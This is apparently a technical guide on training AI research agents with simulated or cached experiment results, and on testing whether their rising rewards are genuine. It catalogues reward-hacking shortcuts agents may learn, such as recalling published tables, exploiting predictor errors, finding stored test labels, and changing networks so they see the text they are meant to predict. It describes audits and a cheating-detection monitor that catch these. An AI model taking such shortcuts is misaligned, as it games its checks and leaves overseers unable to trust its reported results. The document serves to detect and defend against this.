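Some failures never occur at small scale. An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 768 pixels takes up 2.4 megabytes, so a program can easily load 147 of them into memory. With 196,157 images, it would need 463 gigabytes and would probably crash. A large model's loss can also shoot up after days of training, which a 90-second run can't reveal. SandMLE also excludes rollouts that exceed its time limit from the updates, so the agent isn't penalised for slow programs.

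### One budget, three choices

Suppose a builder has 6,000 GPU-hours to train an agent that improves a language model's training recipe. A live run takes 12 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning needs 20,000 rewards. Live runs alone would provide only 500 rewards. The builder sets aside 50 live runs for testing, which leaves 5,400 GPU-hours.

| Method | What 5,400 GPU-hours provide | When it fits |
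|---|---|---|
| Result table | 15 learning rates × 10 batch sizes × 3 seeds, with unlimited lookups | The agent chooses only a few settings |
| Outcome predictor | 450 live runs as records, plus 20,000 predictions for about $800 | The agent combines known changes whose effects appear late in training |
| Small real runs | 20,000 runs of 16 minutes on one GPU | The agent writes new code, and short runs rank proposals well |

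If the agent only has to choose the learning rate and batch size, the table is best because its results are measured at full scale. The predictor could learn from more than twice as many live runs as LM2LM used for its 24,576 proposals.

In this example, the agent may write any code, which rules out the table. To choose between the other two methods, the builder takes 20 of the agent's proposals and gives each a live run, a 16-minute run and a prediction. This uses about 245 GPU-hours, and the 20 live runs come out of the 50 set aside for testing. Suppose the short runs put 80% of the 190 pairs of proposals in the right order and the predictor 62%. A gap of a few points would mean little, since random guessing has a standard deviation of 8 points with 20 proposals, but a gap of 18 is a good reason to choose the short runs. They will also catch most of the crashes.

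The agent may still learn to favour recipes that do well in the first 16 minutes and fall behind later, like recipe P. Halfway through training, the builder should therefore use live runs to test 15 of the proposals with the highest rewards. If these proposals do no better than the reference recipe, the short runs no longer predict live results well and need to be longer. The last 15 live runs are for the finished agent.

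## Testing whether the agent reasons about experiments or exploits simulated results

An agent whose rewards rise during training on cached or simulated results may be proposing better experiments, or it may have found something that works only in the training setup. The reward curve can look the same in both cases. To tell which is happening, a builder has to change one part of the setup, such as the labels in a table or the results in the agent's history, and see whether the agent's proposals change as they should.

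### Six possible shortcuts

| Shortcut | What the agent does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Names the best entry of a published table from memory | Observed in similar settings |
| Enumeration | Queries the table until the best entry turns up | Only argued |
| Predictor errors | Proposes whatever the predictor overrates | Observed in a research agent |
| Approximate matching | Submits a poor proposal that receives a better one's result | Only argued, though the incentive exists |
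| Stored answers | Finds results or test labels in the files it can reach | Observed in similar settings (related leaks in live runs) |
| Speed | Infers from instant results that nothing ran, and behaves differently | Only argued |

None of these requires the agent to intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. The clearest case comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained an agent with a fixed predictor whose accuracy fell below chance. At step 96, training reinforced proposals that were on average 0.31 reward units worse than their groups.

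An agent can easily try every combination of settings if its queries are unlimited. Guo and colleagues allow at most five proposals per episode, which prevents this within an episode but not over the course of training. With 64 problems per update, five rollouts per problem and five proposals per rollout, the agent can make up to 1,600 lookups in one update. Their reinforcement-learning task has only 18 combinations per experiment, so the agent could memorize the best ones in its weights. That would help on new experiments only if the same settings were best there too.

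Approximate matching can reward the wrong behaviour. In Islam and colleagues' cache, calls with arbitrary results earned the highest average rewards. But neither they nor Guo and colleagues measured whether agents learn to seek such matches. A builder can check this by recording the share of proposals that need matching at each checkpoint, then turning matching off for the final test. If the share rises during training, or many proposals in the final test are invalid, the agent has come to depend on matching.

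An agent that can run commands might also find the results table or the labels used for grading. The simplest protection is to keep both on a separate machine that returns one result per request. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) added a second agent to *ResearchGym*, a set of research tasks for agents, to check the logs and file changes after each run for signs of cheating, such as edits to the evaluation code or suspiciously perfect scores. They tested this agent on planted examples of known kinds of cheating and used the results to improve its instructions. A clean inspection is therefore good evidence against known kinds of cheating but weaker evidence against new ones.

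The evidence that the speed of results affects an agent's behavior is indirect. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents judge elapsed time from the text they see, so an agent might learn to be careless with instant results and behave differently on real hardware. A direct test would give the agent identical results with different timestamps, some a second apart and others hours apart, and compare its next proposals. If the proposals differ in ways that the remaining budget doesn't explain, the builder needs a simulated clock.

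### Memory of published results

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found that language models had memorised many popular tabular datasets word for word, and that they made better predictions on datasets they had seen in training than on datasets released later. Researchers often don't check for memorisation. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that used public datasets and found that none included a contamination analysis.

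These datasets record things like people's incomes or medical measurements rather than the results of training runs. The large architecture tables are probably harder to memorise, because their creators distribute them as binary files rather than text. But papers about them describe the best entries, and Li and colleagues' formula for the best learning rate is also public. Unlike a remembered table entry, which is useful only on that table, the formula is useful on a new model.

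Guo and colleagues left dataset names out of their task descriptions to prevent leaks, although the data-mixture prompt still lists the datasets to be mixed. Even without a name, a model might recognise the unusual grid of learning rates, which includes 0.001953 (2^−9) and 0.002762 (2^−8.5).

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) describes a more direct test, a multiple-choice quiz in which the model picks an original row from among altered copies. The paper compares the model's score with simple non-neural methods, since some answers can be guessed from patterns in the data. The quiz also detects contamination in smaller and open models, where earlier tests failed. This is important because many research agents are small open models.

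A multiple-choice test could check whether a language model has seen a result table. Each question would show a configuration with its real loss and three altered losses, so random guessing would score 25%. If a surrogate fitted to the other entries scores 40% and the language model scores 42%, interpolation could explain the model's score. If the model scores 70%, it has probably seen the table. A low score is less informative, because a model might remember which configuration performed best without remembering its loss.

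A strong first result may come from a default configuration rather than from the agent's recall or reasoning. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested a language model as a hyperparameter tuner on eight datasets. The tuner's strong start came from a fixed default configuration that the program evaluated before calling the language model. The default alone reached 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation. The language model's own proposals added 0.40 percentage points over a budget of 12 evaluations, and they added nothing on held-out test data. Evaluators should therefore check that a trained research agent beats a sensible default before they investigate how it chose its settings.

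New or private tasks keep the agent from relying on recalled results. *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) suggested private datasets and synthetic problems. Garikaparthi and colleagues built their tasks from papers published in 2025, removed each paper's own method from the code and had people check that no hints remained. This protection is temporary, since the training data for a model trained in late 2026 probably includes those papers.

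### Agents exploit live runs too

Some of these problems would exist even if every experiment were actually run. While Si and colleagues were developing their pretraining task, agents several times changed the network in ways that let it see the text it was supposed to predict. The loss came from real runs, but it no longer measured how well the network predicted text. Si and colleagues then fixed the evaluation settings and made the final test reveal one token at a time. In their other task, which trains a model to solve mathematics problems, they kept the validation code where the agent couldn't change it.

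With these safeguards in place, they trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on live results. In the pretraining task, the reward was 1 divided by the loss, or 0 for a failed run. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of training, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. Two simple changes, using a different normalisation layer and averaging the model's recent checkpoints, accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. The agent's written reasoning also became much shorter, probably because ideas that came with long reasoning failed more often.

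The size of the rewards helps explain this. The baseline's loss of 3.255 earns 0.307, and the best recipe from a separate search, with a loss of 3.141, earns 0.318. An idea as good as that recipe therefore gains 0.011 over the baseline, while a crash loses 0.307, about 27 times as much. If every working idea earned 0.307, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would explain the entire rise in average reward, so the agent may have learned mainly to avoid crashes.

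Si and colleagues tried showing the agent earlier results, rewarding length, and penalising similar ideas. None produced clear gains in the first rounds, so they stopped the experiments early.

The live results contained useful information. In the separate search, language models with fixed weights used them to raise accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4% and to cut the time to a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The best human solutions reached 68.8% and 2.1 minutes. With GPT-5, the search also found better recipes than generating the same number of ideas independently did. The collapse into two ideas therefore came from how training used the rewards, so a perfect simulator would not have prevented it.

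### Faults that a substitute adds

| Fault | Live runs | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| The score rewards something other than the goal | Yes | Yes, if the stored or predicted scores share the flaw |
| Safe ideas crowd out ambitious ones | Yes | Yes |
| A lucky run looks like a good idea | Yes, but a rerun can expose it | Yes, and a single stored result never changes |
| The same kind of proposal is overrated every time | Only if the run is too small or the score is flawed | Yes, wherever the predictor is wrong |
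| A proposal receives another proposal's result | No | Yes, with approximate matching |

The builder can find out which kind of fault an agent has exploited by running its highest-reward proposals live and scoring them the same way. If the reward disappears, the cached or simulated result was wrong. If the reward remains, the builder can inspect the code and measure the result on an evaluation that training never used. A proposal that fails this second check has exploited the reward itself, and live training would have had the same problem.

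A substitute can hide a flaw in the score. A predictor given only a short description of an idea may not detect that the idea leaks the answers, so it gives no extra reward for the leak. The flaw then appears only when someone runs the idea, which is another reason to run top-rated proposals before training ends.

### Renaming and shuffling a table

A renaming test checks whether the agent depends on familiar labels. The builder removes model and dataset names, changes the units (for example, from text sequences to tokens) and lists the options in a new order. The meaning and the results stay the same, so an agent that understands the task should do about as well as before. Replacing "learning rate" with "setting A" goes too far, because it also removes information that a researcher could legitimately use.

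An agent that passes doesn't depend on the old wording. It could still recognise the numbers, so the builder should also add some configurations that aren't in the published table. For example, a learning rate of 0.0023 lies between two entries on Guo and colleagues' grid, so getting its results would take a few live runs.

Shuffling instead keeps the configurations and randomly reassigns their results. In a shuffled table of 120 entries, an agent that proposes five different configurations has a 5/120, or 4.2%, chance of finding the best one, whatever it knew beforehand. If it does much better, it is getting the answers some other way. If it keeps proposing the original table's best configuration and ones close to it after they return poor results, it is relying on prior knowledge.

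*LM-Searcher* (2025), a language model trained to search for network designs, performed significantly worse when its developers randomised which scores belonged to which networks in NAS-Bench-201. It therefore uses the scores it receives. But a simple program that copies the best network so far and changes one part would also do worse, so the test doesn't show that LM-Searcher understands why some networks are better.

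### Changing the results in the agent's history

Hiding an agent's experiment results shows whether it benefits from seeing them. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with live runs on 30 tasks taken from research code. An agent sees a baseline run and then changes the settings five times, with each run using about 10% of the original training budget. A score of 0 means the agent matched the baseline, and 1 means it matched the published result.

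Qwen3-32B scored 0.148 when it saw the results of its own changes and 0.052 when it didn't. The share of final configurations that beat the baseline fell from 60% with results to 50% without them. Seeing results helped in all seven research areas, though in reinforcement learning it raised the score only from 0.346 to 0.349. The score counts only the last configuration, so part of the benefit may have come from returning to settings that had already worked, which requires remembering scores but little reasoning.

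Evidence from biology is mixed. Shuffling made no difference in Gupta and colleagues' gene experiments, but when *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) later hid the results of gene-editing experiments, every language model it tested performed worse. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation, and replacing a detailed diagnostic report with one score made almost no difference. Whether an agent uses results evidently depends on the model and the task, so each trained agent needs its own test.

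Hiding results also makes the prompt unfamiliar, which could itself lower performance. Altering the results avoids this. In the following invented example, an agent has tried three learning rates and must choose a fourth.

| History | Loss at 0.001 | Loss at 0.002 | Loss at 0.004 | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.30 | 3.26 | 3.24 | Try a higher rate |
| Reversed | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.30 | Try a lower rate |

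The builder samples eight proposals from each version, compares the average learning rates and repeats this for 50 different histories. An agent that ignores the results would shift its average learning rate in the right direction about half the time by chance. If the tested agent does so in at least 33 of the 50 cases, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.03). The test needs no live runs, because only the agent's next proposal matters. The altered numbers must be plausible, since a good researcher might distrust an impossible loss.

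An agent that passes this test is using the results, but a simple rule such as "keep going in the direction that helped" would also pass. A harder version uses two training logs that end at the same poor final loss. In one, the loss suddenly shoots up, which suggests that the learning rate is too high. In the other, it falls slowly and steadily, which suggests that a higher rate or a longer run might help. An agent that looks only at the final loss will respond to both logs the same way.

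### Holding out a model family

An agent trained without one family of models and then tested on that family can't rely on memory of the family's results in the substitute. Lin and colleagues' agent passed such a test on Qwen3, with an average gain more than twice that of GPT-6-sol. However, it did better than GPT-6-sol from only 62.5% of the 12 starting points, equivalent to 7.5 wins, which could easily happen by chance. A few very large gains account for much of its lead.

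The choice of family also matters, because Qwen3 benefits from the optimizer that the agent learned to favour on OLMo-3. NanoChat would be a harder test for an agent trained on the other families, because the same optimizer made it worse by an average of 0.044 bits per byte when the untrained model proposed it.

An agent without any NanoChat results can't be expected to know this at first, so the builder could give it a history in which the optimizer has already failed once on NanoChat. If the agent keeps proposing the optimizer, it has probably learned to favour that change regardless of the results. If it stops, it can at least use new evidence to correct a habit. Guo and colleagues' reversed-optimum test, in which the best training settings become the worst test settings, serves a similar purpose.

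### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence that it learned principles, because a language model can write a convincing justification for almost any choice, including one it made from memory. Guo and colleagues present their agent's reasoning as such evidence, but in their learning-rate example the justification didn't match the choice.

They also interpret the gradual rise in reward as a sign that the agent was learning principles rather than memorising configurations, but an agent that memorised the table a few entries at a time would also improve gradually.

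A better test treats the explanation as a prediction about the agent's behaviour. If the agent writes that larger models need lower learning rates, the builder can double the model size in the prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the agent chooses a lower rate, as it should. If the agent's choices match its stated reasons across many such changes, the explanation is at least a useful summary of what the agent does, though it may not describe how the model arrived at those choices.

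### How many live runs an audit needs

Lin and colleagues' updated predictor had a pairwise accuracy of 0.61 at step 96, which a small live audit can't tell apart from random guessing. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the required number of independent pairs is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is the predictor's true accuracy. With p = 0.61, this is ((0.98 + 0.41) / 0.11)², or about 160 pairs.

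| True pairwise accuracy | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 783 |
| 0.61 | 160 |
| 0.70 | 47 |
| 0.80 | 20 |

If every pair uses two new proposals, 160 pairs require 320 live runs. Running four proposals from each starting point requires fewer runs because four proposals form six pairs. These pairs share proposals, so they aren't independent. If the predictions were unrelated to the real results, the six pairs would carry about as much information as 4.2 independent ones, and the audit would need about 39 starting points and 156 live runs. At LM2LM's average of roughly $196 per run, that would cost about $31,000, not much less than the $39,200 for all the live runs behind LM2LM's training rewards.

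Lin and colleagues ran four proposals from each of 60 starting points and kept the results out of the predictor's records. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the starting points. The 60 starting points come from only seven tasks, and 17 of them come from one NanoChat task. Starting points on the same task probably have similar errors, so accuracy on a new task is less certain than these estimates suggest.

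An audit can detect a large overestimate with far fewer live runs than a full test of the ranking requires. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 reward units, about ten runs are enough to detect an average overestimate of 2 units, while detecting one of 0.85 units takes about 45. A builder who can't run the full test can therefore still check for overestimates, which training tends to amplify.

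Passing an audit shows that the substitute was informative about the proposals tested, but not how the agent chose them. A good average can also hide one overrated change, so the builder should also group the results by type of change and look for types with high predicted rewards and low real ones.

### Following the gap across checkpoints

To track whether the problem is growing, which a single audit can't show, the builder fixes a set of starting points before training and has the agent make new proposals from them at every checkpoint. The builder records each proposal's predicted reward, runs a random sample of the proposals live and puts the real results on the same scale as the predictions. The sample has to be random because the proposals with the highest predicted rewards will look overrated even when the predictor is right on average. The figures below are invented.

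| Training step | Average predicted reward | Average real reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 96 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Up to step 32, the agent improves as much as the predictor indicates. The constant gap of 0.2 does little harm if it affects all proposals equally. Between steps 64 and 96, the predicted reward rises by 0.7 while the real reward falls by 0.4, so the agent is learning to exploit the predictor. The builder should add the new live results to the predictor's records and resume training from the step 64 checkpoint.

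If the predictor changes during training, the gap can shrink without any improvement in the agent's proposals. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by scoring the same proposals with both the old and the new records.

At every training step, Yang and colleagues measure the average squared difference between corrected predictions and real scores on the groups they actually run. This gives an early warning of prediction error without separate runs. But if a builder uses the same results to correct the predictions and to measure their error, the error will look smaller than it is on new proposals, so the builder should keep some real results out of the correction. The average over all tasks can also stay low while the predictor fails badly on one of them, so the builder should track the error for each task separately.
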